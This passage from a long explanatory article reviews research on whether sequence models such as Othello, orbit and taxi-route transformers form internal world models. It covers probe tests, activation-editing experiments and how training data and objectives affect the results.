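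In a second experiment, which supports the idea more directly, the team fine-tuned pretrained Othello models to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board exactly. The errors tended to involve discs that didn't affect which moves were legal next.

### Probe scores and performance on ordinary tasks

Predicting the coin-toss labels is useful only as a test. To see whether the scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three real questions about the board: whether it holds more black or white discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The table gives the accuracy of untrained and pretrained networks.

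| Network | More black or white | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 85.6% | 81.6% → 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6% → 90.1% | 86.4% → 92.7% | 95.3% → 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4% → 95.6% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 96.7% → 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6% → 93.7% | 88.8% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1% → 97.0% | 89.1% → 97.6% | 96.9% → 99.5% |

Pretraining helped every network on every question. The transformer gained 20 percentage points on the first question, although the probe found no benefit from its pretraining. One possible reason for the difference is that all three questions depend on simple counts of discs, which are easy to compute from a representation that stores the board square by square. Labels assigned to each board by coin toss have no such pattern, so the network has to learn to distinguish whole boards from only a few examples.

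Networks with a higher ratio of R-IB to (1 − D-IB), which combines the two probe scores, tended to transfer worse on all three questions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models with better probe scores transfer better. They report the ratio's correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a sign, but recalculating them from the published scores shows that all three are negative.

Most of this comes from the untrained RNN, which behaves much like the coin-tossing learner. Its D-IB is 0.990, so its ratio is 0.228 ÷ 0.010, or about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. Among the five pretrained networks alone, the correlations are still negative (about −0.6 to −0.7). R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy across all ten networks (0.53, 0.59 and 0.77). The experiment therefore gives some support for R-IB as a predictor of transfer, but none for the combined score.

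### Planets and the law of gravity

The orbit experiment draws on the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those orbits with a force that also explains other kinds of motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were very accurate, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved.

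When the team fine-tuned this model on functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple oracle given the true state.

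Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. Their appendix casts doubt on this, because the five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, all labelled by the same fine-tuned model. A single function doesn't follow a different law on each random draw, so the differences mainly show that the search for a formula is unstable when no simple one fits. The results still support the weaker conclusion that the predicted forces do not obey Newton's law.

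### A different state that predicts equally well

A model can fail the probe because it uses a different correct description of the world from the one the tester chose. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits, using continuous coordinates. Models that could see 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). Models limited to two positions encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

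Kepler's ellipses are a coherent model of a single planet's orbit, and in these experiments the longer context also gave more accurate predictions. A probe built around Newton's state can't distinguish a model like Kepler's from unrelated shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues also examined the orbit model that the 2025 study released. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and begins training with no information about which bins are neighbours. The best linear readout of position from its token embeddings, the input vectors that represent the bins, had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that such a model cannot compute distances accurately and so cannot compute forces. But the readout did not cover later layers, which could still compute positions more precisely.

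### What fine-tuning does to the model

Fine-tuning alters the network that the probe is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout from the unchanged network. It tested both on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
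|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from the coordinates alone | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers, and the neurons that changed most tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely afterwards. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the force and that the test removed the evidence of this.

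The opposite mistake is to credit pretraining with what a network learned during the test. One of their networks predicted simulated supernova explosions poorly, and a readout of the gas's internal energy from the unchanged network had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but it did so by training the network on the new task, so the lower error showed little about what the network had learned before. Comparing pretrained networks with untrained ones, as the lattice and Othello experiments do, guards against this mistake but not the first.

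The orbit comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two methods used different data. The readout was fitted to examples as varied as the original training data, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Fine-tuning on the varied examples, or fitting the readout to the same-mass examples, would show how much of the gap comes from the data. The table also lacks a readout from an untrained network. In Othello, that baseline showed that a network with random weights preserves some of the state.

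Even a fair readout would not measure the same thing as the inductive bias probe, because a network can encode the state in a form that a few fine-tuning examples do not lead it to use. Othello may be such a case. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a linear probe that reads 99.4% of squares correctly from an Othello transformer. When the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels. That network differs from the one in the inductive bias experiment, and Internò and colleagues did not test Othello or the lattice. Applying a frozen readout and fine-tuning to the same Othello network, with the same labelled boards, would show whether the low scores occur because the network does not encode the board or because fine-tuning does not lead it to use that encoding.

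## Finding where inside the model a failure arises

An illegal turn by a taxi model can have several causes. The network may have encoded a street that does not exist. It may have encoded the right streets but not use them when it picks a turn. Or it may use them but represent the taxi as being at the wrong intersection, and so pick a turn that would be legal there. The output looks the same in each case, so tests of which sequences the model accepts cannot distinguish these causes.

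Beckmann and colleagues looked for the cause of the random-walk taxi model's failures. The model has 48 layers, each of which computes 1,600 numbers for every token of a ride. The researchers read these activations during rides and edited them to see which turns changed. They left the weights unchanged, so the procedure could not overwrite what the network had learned, as fine-tuning can. They conclude that the network holds an accurate map and uses it, but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it.

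### Reading the current intersection

To find out how the network encodes an intersection v, the researchers averaged the activations from many training rides at moments when the taxi was at v. Call this average c_v, and the average over all intersections c̄. The difference

u_v = c_v − c̄

is the *intersection direction* of v. To read the taxi's position in a new ride, a program finds the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations.

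This works best at layer 18. In 4,000 rides held back from the averaging, the program identified the right intersection at 99.7% of about 202,000 positions, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. In a second set of 6,000 rides, it identified 99.6% of the 4,497 visited intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits, and the worst intersection on 78%.

The intersection directions also reflect geography. A linear readout fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988 for both. An untrained network of the same design gave 0.53 and 0.47, so some geography appears in such averages even without training.

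### Teleporting the taxi

A probe may be able to read a position from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that position to predict the next turn. In most of the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained, the board that a probe read had no causal role in the prediction. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the taxi model uses its encoded position by editing that position, a method they call *teleportation*.

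1. Choose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn away from it but need different turns. Suppose D lies east of X and south of T.
2. Give the model a ride to D whose only turn so far ends at X.
3. At layer 11, subtract 1.5 times the direction of X from the activations of the last token, and add 1.5 times the direction of T.
4. Let the remaining layers run. The edit succeeds if the model's most probable token is now south.

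The input still describes a taxi at X, so only the edit can explain a switch from east to south. In 200 trial cases, the edit succeeded 93.0% of the time. Without an edit, the model never chose the turn from T, and when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead, the model chose that turn in 8.0% of cases. The researchers then ran all 24,877 suitable cases, which cover 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of these intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the cases, and for 65.8% it worked in every case.

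The experiment shows that the network uses its encoded position to pick a turn. Because these rides are one turn long and one turn from their goal, the experiment does not show how reliably the network does so late in a long ride.

### Recovering the streets

A street map also has to show which turns are legal at each intersection and where they lead. To identify the legal turns, the researchers took the average activations for each intersection and applied the network's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities. At layer 31, the turns with a probability above 1% exactly matched the legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. In a similar comparison with a 3% cutoff, always guessing the most common set of turns would have been right for 9.6% of intersections.

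They used two tests of where the streets lead. In the *steering test*, they inserted one intersection's direction into a neutral prompt, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five of 4,516 for 93.3%.

In the *probing test*, the researchers trained one linear readout for each of the eight compass labels. The readout for north had to use the activations during an ordinary ride to produce the direction of the intersection to the north, whether or not the taxi went there. The researchers excluded a quarter of the starting intersections from training and tested the readouts on those. The readouts identified the correct intersection in 89.2% of cases, compared with 0.03% for readouts trained on shuffled answers.

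The second test has the higher score but is weaker evidence about streets, because its trained readout could supply part of the answer. The intersection directions encode location, so the readout could learn a general rule such as "shift north and take the nearest intersection". In the steering test, the network has to carry out the step itself.

### Keeping track of position and heading for the goal

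The taxi model works out its current position mostly from positions it has already computed, rather than by replaying every turn from the origin. On rides of 27 to 34 turns, the researchers erased the encoded positions at all earlier tokens, and the share of current positions they could read fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent earlier position gave 60.0%, keeping six gave 91.7%, and keeping twenty gave 99.2%. Erasing the encoded turns instead of the positions lowered the share only to 99.0%.

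Knowing the position and the legal turns is enough to drive legally, but not to arrive. The network also encodes the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. To find it, they sorted moments from training rides into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the goal, θ_b, and averaged the activations in each group, μ_b, after removing most of the effect of the current intersection. Two weighted sums then give two axes:

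v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

Here h is the activation vector minus the overall mean, and v_cos and v_sin are the two axes scaled to length 1. The encoded bearing is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to h · v_cos and h · v_sin. At layer 16, the encoded bearing differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1°.

When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18.1° after up to 12 turns. Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of turns legal but cut the share of rides that reached goals 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of axes instead left that share at 94%. Making legal turns and reaching distant goals therefore depend on different parts of the activations.

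Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. The model learned from random walks, and on trips of 10 to 25 moves its successful routes were 3.72 times as long as the shortest ones. Pushing the activations along this direction cut the ratio to 1.26, but it also reduced the share of rides that ended at the goal from 94.7% to 88.6%. Without such an edit, wandering can leave the taxi far from its goal late in a ride, the situation in which most of its errors occur.

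### Thousands of intersections in a small space

The network has to fit 4,516 intersection directions into 1,600 dimensions, and about 244 of those dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the directions. Most of the directions therefore cannot be perpendicular to each other, and the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48°. Researchers call this shared storage *superposition*. It causes interference, because activity along one direction also raises the readings of overlapping directions.

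A simplified calculation shows when interference causes a mix-up. Let s be the strength of the activations along the true intersection's direction, which is the *position signal*. Let c be the cosine of the angle between that direction and a wrong one. The wrong intersection's reading is then c × s plus whatever unrelated activity, e, happens to lie along its direction. It overtakes the true one when

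c × s + e > s, or e > (1 − c) × s.

At the ends of the prefixes that the researchers inspected in the compression test, the median signal was around 430 and the typical unrelated activity around 50. At that signal, a wrong intersection with a cosine of 0.65 needs unrelated activity above 150, three times the typical level. This is rare because few intersections are that similar to the true one. An almost unrelated intersection, with a cosine of 0.08, needs nearly 400. If the signal drops to 171, however, the almost unrelated intersection needs only 157, and there are thousands of such intersections, so some are likely to reach that level by chance.

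### Why many slips are harmless

The overlapping directions tend to be similar for intersections with the same set of legal turns, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and averaged the directions in each group. For 91% of intersections, the most similar average was their own group's. This figure is somewhat inflated because each group's average includes the intersection being compared, which matters most in small groups. In a comparison without this problem, 61% of intersections had the same legal turns as the intersection with the most similar direction.

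In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of grouping in a much smaller world. They trained GPT-2 on random walks through four-by-four grids. In the middle layers, the activations for the squares formed a map of the grid. In the last layers, the activations for edge squares grouped by the moves those squares shared, and the activations for the central squares, which allow all four moves, merged into one cluster.

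Suppose the taxi is at an intersection with exits north and south, and the activations briefly represent a different intersection with the same two exits. Whichever exit the model picks is legal at both intersections. On the next turn, the positions it encoded a few moves earlier can correct the error. On the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps, the strongest intersection direction was wrong at 1.5% of steps. In 68% of the cases that the researchers could follow up, it was right again within five moves.

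The inductive bias experiments found the same tendency to merge states that allow the same next moves, and their designers treated it as a flaw. The taxi model has this tendency as well as a separate direction for nearly every intersection. The merging limits the damage when one of them is misread, but it also makes the next-token test miss those misreadings.

### When a wrong intersection produces an illegal turn

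The protection fails as the position signal weakens. The table gives medians for slips the model recovered from and for two kinds of slip that led to an illegal turn.

| Outcome | Position signal | Cosine between wrong and true direction | Overlap in legal turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, then recovery | 360 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Fatal slip | 244 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

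When the signal is weaker, the wrong intersection resembles the true one less, and a turn that is legal at one is less likely to be legal at the other.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its goal. Positions with at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of positions on training-like rides. On the trips used for map drawing, they make up 5.4% of positions but 57.4% of illegal turns. Unlikely routes and true intersections with many similar neighbours also weaken the signal.

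Beckmann and colleagues classified the illegal turns in three of the tests.

| Kind of failure | Activations just before the illegal turn | Map-drawing trips | Detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | A wrong, mostly unrelated intersection is strongest | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| Fatal slip | A wrong but somewhat similar intersection is strongest | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
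| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones are active too | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to stop is active although the goal is far away | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns on the map-drawing trips (6%) came from unlucky sampling, where the model gave illegal turns a combined probability below 0.1%.

These categories cover nearly all cases, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because their definitions exclude very little. A silent slip, for example, requires only that the illegal turn be legal at one of the dozen or so most active wrong intersections. A random intersection would allow the turn in 32% of these cases, so the chance that at least one of twelve random intersections would allow it is about 99% (1 − 0.68¹²). The most active wrong intersection allowed the turn in 55% of cases, which is more than the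 32% expected by chance but far from all.

The experiments that change the activations are more convincing. Just before a fatal slip, removing the unrelated activity from the position dimensions cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%. The reduction was 90% for silent slips, 74% for give-up slips and 63% for full corruption. Restoring the position signal helped most with full corruption, where it cut the probability by 75%. In the detour test, random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9%.

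The researchers could also cause the error. In 400 rides that were going well, they added the direction of a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the two higher strengths they tried, the model's top choice became illegal in 42% and 48% of cases, and every illegal turn was one that exists at the wrong intersection. Adding a random direction did this in at most 12% of cases.

It is less clear why the signal weakens. In 800 rides, the researchers changed only the destination token, moving the goal from a few moves away to 30 or more. The signal for the taxi's true position fell in 86.5% of rides, even though that position had not changed. The researchers suspect a learned adjustment but don't know its purpose. The unrelated activity is not pure noise. When the researchers averaged it over 24 visits to the same intersection, 30% of its size remained, compared with 21% for random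 noise, so some of it may encode something that nobody has identified.

### What the detour test measured

Vafa and colleagues used detours to test whether a model can handle unexpected turns. In the random-walk model, a single forced turn changed the internal position signal about as much as a turn the model generated itself, so it was not much of a disruption.

The damage builds up because the least likely legal turn nearly always leads away from the goal. After dozens of forced turns, the taxi has followed an improbable route and is still far from its destination. Positions with at least 40 turns taken and 20 remaining make up 32.3% of those in the harshest detour test, 15.0% on the map-drawing trips and 0.4% on training-like rides. For this model, the test therefore measures how well it handles long, unusual routes more than how well it replans after one closed road.

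This doesn't carry over to the two shortest-path models, which usually failed after a single detour.

### What the compression test measured

Beckmann and colleagues checked whether a failed compression pair means that the model did not recognise two prefixes as leading to the same place. They inspected 146 pairs, of which 94 failed, and in every pair they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both prefixes.

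They then varied the difficulty of the remaining trip. They fixed two 12-turn routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination token, which put the goal anywhere from a few to 99 moves away.

| Distance to the goal (moves) | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
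| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Both prefixes still gave the right intersection in 419 of the 420 combinations of pair and distance. Longer continuations, which give the model more chances to fail, explain little of the drop in score in the lower half of the table. Across the last three rows, the length hardly changes, while the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 and illegal turns become about eight times as frequent.

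The 31–45 row also bears on whether the random-walk model is slightly unreliable about most states or badly wrong about some. Each pair has 30 continuations of about 83 tokens, so a rate of 1.18 illegal turns per thousand tokens means nearly three per pair on average, yet 70% of the pairs passed. If the illegal turns were spread evenly, only about one pair in twenty would have had none. Either the illegal turns cluster in a minority of pairs, or the model often accepts the same illegal turn after both prefixes.

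The compression failures can be real even when the correct intersection can be read from the model after both prefixes. At the token where a pair fails, the two rides have the same current state, the same destination and the same turns since the prefixes ended, so only the prefixes differ. If the model accepts the token in one ride and rejects it in the other, something about the earlier route is still affecting its predictions, perhaps dozens of turns later. The model has encoded the same intersection for both histories without fully merging them. A weak position signal would make these remaining differences matter more, which fits the researchers' account. Counting how many of the rejected tokens were legal turns would show how often the failures come from illegal turns.

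### Reinforcing the true position

If the model fails because it no longer represents its location correctly, supplying the correct location should help. The researchers repeated the tests, this time adding the direction that represents the true intersection to the model's activations after every turn.

| Test | Original model | With the true position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
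| Map-drawing trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Harshest adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

All three results improved, so lost position is part of the cause in each test. On the map-drawing trips it appears to be the main cause. But about three quarters of the detour failures and two thirds of the compression failures remained.

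Some of the remaining detour failures are probably stops in the wrong place, which made up about 29% of failures in a larger run without the edit. Others may persist because the edit was too weak, since the researchers used one layer and one strength and did not remove the unrelated activity that also causes errors. There may also be a cause they have not found. Repeating the tests with stronger edits, and with the unrelated activity removed throughout the ride, would help separate these possibilities.

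The edit also relied on a program that followed the taxi on the true map and supplied the correct position after each turn. The improvement shows that the network can use a correct position when given one, but not that it could have tracked the position by itself.

### The shortest-path models

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three of the original taxi models.

| Measurement | Shortest-path | Noisy shortest-path | Random-walk |
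|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in over half of cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersections identified by the probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose legal turns are all read correctly | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

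For the two shortest-path models, the internal and behavioural evidence agree. These models do poorly on compression and distinction, fail after most detours, and show little sign of a usable map. They do, however, have a working goal compass, almost as accurate as the random-walk model's.

However, the 12.7% figure depends on the method. Vafa and colleagues' state probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the same model. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a probe and got 92.3%, compared with 53.9% when they used averages. The activations therefore contain the taxi's position most of the time, but not as one fixed direction for each intersection.

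The trained probe gives a more accurate reading of the taxi's position than the averages do, but it is less effective for changing that position. Editing along the probe's directions teleported the shortest-path taxi in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits using the averages. Without an edit, the rate was 2.5%.

The shortest-path model's top choice is legal almost every time on ordinary routes, but its intersection directions give the full set of legal turns for only 18.1% of intersections. The model must therefore get most of its legal turns from something else, such as familiar stretches of route.

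The grid experiment of Baumgartner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They erased the activations for all past compass directions, one layer at a time. In the network trained on random walks, erasing them in the early layers ruined performance on longer loops, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect because the network had already stored its position separately. Networks trained to produce shortest paths did not make this switch and continued to depend on the individual directions. Training one of these networks on random walks as context made it more flexible but did not remove the dependence. Unlike in the taxi study, each grid was new to the network, and the prompt had to reveal its layout.

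### Maps that a model encodes but does not use

The random-walk taxi model uses its map but sometimes gets the taxi's position on it wrong. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that other models encode a map but fail to use it. They call such a representation *inert*, as opposed to *deployable*.

Researchers arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a hidden grid or line and gave four language models a long list of words produced by moving between neighbours. As the list grew, the models' activations for the words increasingly matched the layout. The models, from Google's Gemma 3 and the OLMo 2 family, could reliably name a valid next word when the list was part of their own reply. They did much worse when the same list was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, even though they encoded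 the layout equally well in both cases.

In a second task, the prompt also gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models applied the rule correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule itself explains only part of the failure.

These language models and the taxi model would score similarly well on a state probe, but teleportation, or another edit to the encoded state, distinguishes them.

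### Two claims about the same network

The 2024 and 2026 studies make different claims that are mostly compatible. Vafa and colleagues define recovery only in terms of which sequences a model accepts. The random-walk model still fails by this definition, regardless of its activations.

Beckmann and colleagues claim that the network encodes the intersections and streets and uses this encoding to choose its turns. They appeal to two conditions from the philosophy of representation: an encoding should share the structure of what it represents, and the system should use this match. The evidence that the network meets both conditions is strong on ordinary rides.

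Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model also supports the 2026 reading. It allows approximate matches, since networks rarely compute anything perfectly, and it requires only that the network represent the current state, not the effects of actions. The street tests therefore test more than it requires. To exclude trivial cases, the definition also requires that no equally simple function could read the state directly from the input. The taxi model probably meets this condition too. Adding up the turns could give a rough location, but hardly the exact intersection among thousands, and the original state probe was right only 10% of the time on an untrained network.

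The two studies conflict over the cause of the failures. Vafa and colleagues wrote that the detour results illustrate "how faulty world models can prove problematic", and they took their control with corrupted routes as evidence against the idea that the model has a correct map and makes a few slips. Evidence from inside the network contradicts their explanation for the random-walk model. The network's map is largely right, and many of the false streets in the drawing come from turns that are legal at some other intersection. Their explanation still fits the shortest-path models. As of early December 2026, Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis independently.

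A model with a good map of the streets still takes wrong turns if it loses track of its position on long routes. The cause makes little difference to a passenger, but someone trying to fix the model would have to improve its tracking rather than its map.

The 2024 paper opened with the hope of obtaining a city map from directions alone. The accurate map inside the random-walk network does not yet fulfil that hope, because Beckmann and colleagues computed the intersection directions using labels from the true map that gave the taxi's intersection after every turn. Their method can check a network's map of a known city, but extracting the map of an unknown one would need a way to find the intersections in the activations without such labels.

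## What raises the scores: training data and training objective

The kind of route a taxi model trained on made a large difference to its scores. Training data also made a large difference in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested the two transformers that Li and colleagues had trained, which have the same design and size. One was trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The last two columns give the share of games without an illegal move when the tester overruled 10% of the model's choices.

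| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Random detours | Adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The older checks also ranked the random-game model above the championship model, but they made the championship model look much closer to correct than it is. On games held back from training, the championship model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model. The best state probe made errors on 9.4% of tiles for the championship model and 1.7% for the random-game model. Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on these checks, which is only roughly true.

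The compression score of 0.00, by contrast, exaggerates the championship model's inconsistency. Each pair is tested on about 1,500 moves and fails if the model rejects any of them, so a model that independently rejected one move in 280 would already score 0.00. The score shows that the championship model is inconsistent, but not by how much.

The detour results are easier to interpret. When the tester overruled 1% of moves, about 45% of games contained at least one overruled move. The share of valid games fell from 100% to 66% with random detours and to 70% with adversarial ones, so between two thirds and three quarters of the affected games failed. The model trained on random games completed at least 96% of its games at every detour rate up to 50%.

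### What expert games leave out

The two-column game shows how a model trained on good play can fail to learn the rules. Suppose the experts always answer a disc in one column with a disc in the other, so they play only ABAB and BABA. The alternator, which never repeats a token, predicts these games as well as any model could, so training on more of them would not improve its predictions. Alternating never puts a third disc in a column during a four-move game, so the model can predict these games without learning that a column holds only two discs.

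Distinguishing the prefixes AB and BA even helps a model predict the next move in these games. Both prefixes lead to the same state, but the experts always continue with A after AB and with B after BA.

Random play produces all six possible games. AABB and BBAA each occur a quarter of the time, and the other four each occur an eighth of the time. The alternator gives probability zero to at least one move in three quarters of randomly played games, so training would push it away from its rule. After either AB or BA, the next move is now equally likely to be A or B, so a model predicts best if it treats the two prefixes alike.

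The tests also favor random play because they count a move as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. If an Othello position has 20 legal moves and a player picks one at random, each has a probability of 5%. A model of expert play may give a legal but terrible move less than 1%, so the test counts it as rejected. This could partly explain the championship model's recall of 0.27, as with the shortest-path taxi model. The detour tests avoid this problem because they require only a legal reply, but the championship model still fails them.

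(The untrained network's recall of 0.14 probably comes from the threshold too. Spreading probability evenly over Othello's 60 tokens gives each 1.7%, so random weights are enough to push some tokens above 1% after one prefix and below it after another.)

### Variety or quantity

The Othello comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the two models also trained on different amounts of data. Li and colleagues trained one model on about 112,000 championship games (80% of the roughly 140,000 they had) and the other on 20 million random games, roughly 180 times as many. Game length is not a confound, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives averages of 59.8 moves for championship games and 60.0 for random ones.

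The chess results suggest that the amount of training data matters a lot. Balogh and Jelasity included random games in their study because of the Othello and taxi findings, but with 500,000 training games, random play gave no advantage. A random opponent beat the model trained on random games 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on high-quality games. However, the noisy shortest-path taxi model processed more tokens than the random-walk model and still did far worse, which suggests that the difference came from the kind of route rather than the amount of training.

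The tests also favour models trained on random play, because the Othello prefixes come from random games. To separate the three explanations, researchers could train a transformer on about 112,000 random games, then test it and the championship model on prefixes from both random and championship games.

### A near-perfect score from many local rules

The random-game model comes close to recovery, but this doesn't show how it computes which moves are legal. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, presents evidence that the network combines many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than applying one procedure to every square as a programmer would.

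One such rule applies when a player has just moved on A4 and the neighbouring tiles B4 and C4 are already occupied. A particular neuron then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". The rule is sometimes wrong, since B4 or C4 may hold the player's own disc, but later layers usually correct the error in the board representation.

Other neurons respond to the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, counting each location separately. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when the board contains a pattern from a certain group and inactive otherwise. Three of the eight layers contain neurons that do this almost perfectly for 75.2% of the patterns. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 points on average and changed the probability of other moves by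 only 0.03 points. The small effect suggests that no single neuron is essential. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

The network's design makes some of this unavoidable. The obvious procedure updates the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. A commenter on the post points out that any program looks like a mass of local checks when those checks run in parallel. On this view, the network could still be following an algorithm if a short description generates all its rules.

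A compression score of 0.98 is consistent with this, because a large set of local rules can accept the right sequences, just as a complete lookup table can. A high score therefore does not show that the model uses a simple internal procedure. It also does not guarantee easy transfer, since a similar Othello transformer did poorly on the inductive bias probe.

The local rules affect where errors are likely. Unlike a general procedure, which works as well on unfamiliar boards as on familiar ones, separate rules may not cover arrangements that were rare in training. The researchers suggest that such gaps could explain the 0.01% of the model's choices that are still illegal. Random test games seldom reach those boards, so a search for illegal moves, like the one used on the chess models, would test this explanation better than more random games.

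### Predicting the next internal state

Better data can improve a model, and so can a different training objective. A transformer can attend to every earlier token when it predicts the next one, so ordinary training does not require it to summarise the past. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) adds a training task that encourages such a summary.

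Let hₜ be the output of the transformer's last layer after token t, the vector from which it computes the next token's probabilities. A second, much smaller network, ψ, receives hₜ and the token that actually comes next, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

ĥₜ₊₁ = ψ(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Training minimises the usual next-token error plus two other terms: the distance between the prediction ĥₜ₊₁ and the real hₜ₊₁, and the difference between the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. In the taxi experiment, training also applied ψ repeatedly to predict up to eight steps ahead. After training, the researchers can discard ψ and run the transformer as usual.

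The aim is for hₜ to become a *belief state*, a summary that is as useful for predicting the future as the full history. A summary bₜ of the tokens x₁ to xₜ is a belief state if

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | bₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ).

For random play in the two-column game, the two disc counts are a belief state. For the random-walk taxi routes, the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far would be enough for a belief state.

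Teoh and colleagues prove that hₜ is a belief state if the model predicts the next token's probabilities exactly and ψ predicts the next vector exactly. This is because hₜ then contains everything needed to generate the rest of the sequence. The transformer's output step turns hₜ into probabilities for the next token. Once that token is known, ψ gives hₜ₊₁, which yields probabilities for the following token, and so on.

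Next-token prediction alone does not ensure this. In the two-column game with random play, the next move is A or B with probability one half each, whether the prefix is A or B. A transformer could therefore produce the same vector h after both prefixes and still predict perfectly, because it can look back at the earlier moves at later steps. The added task rules this out. If the next move is A, the first game reaches AA, where only B is legal, and the second reaches BA, where both moves are legal. The next vectors must therefore differ, but ψ would receive the same h and the same token in both games, so it could not predict both vectors.

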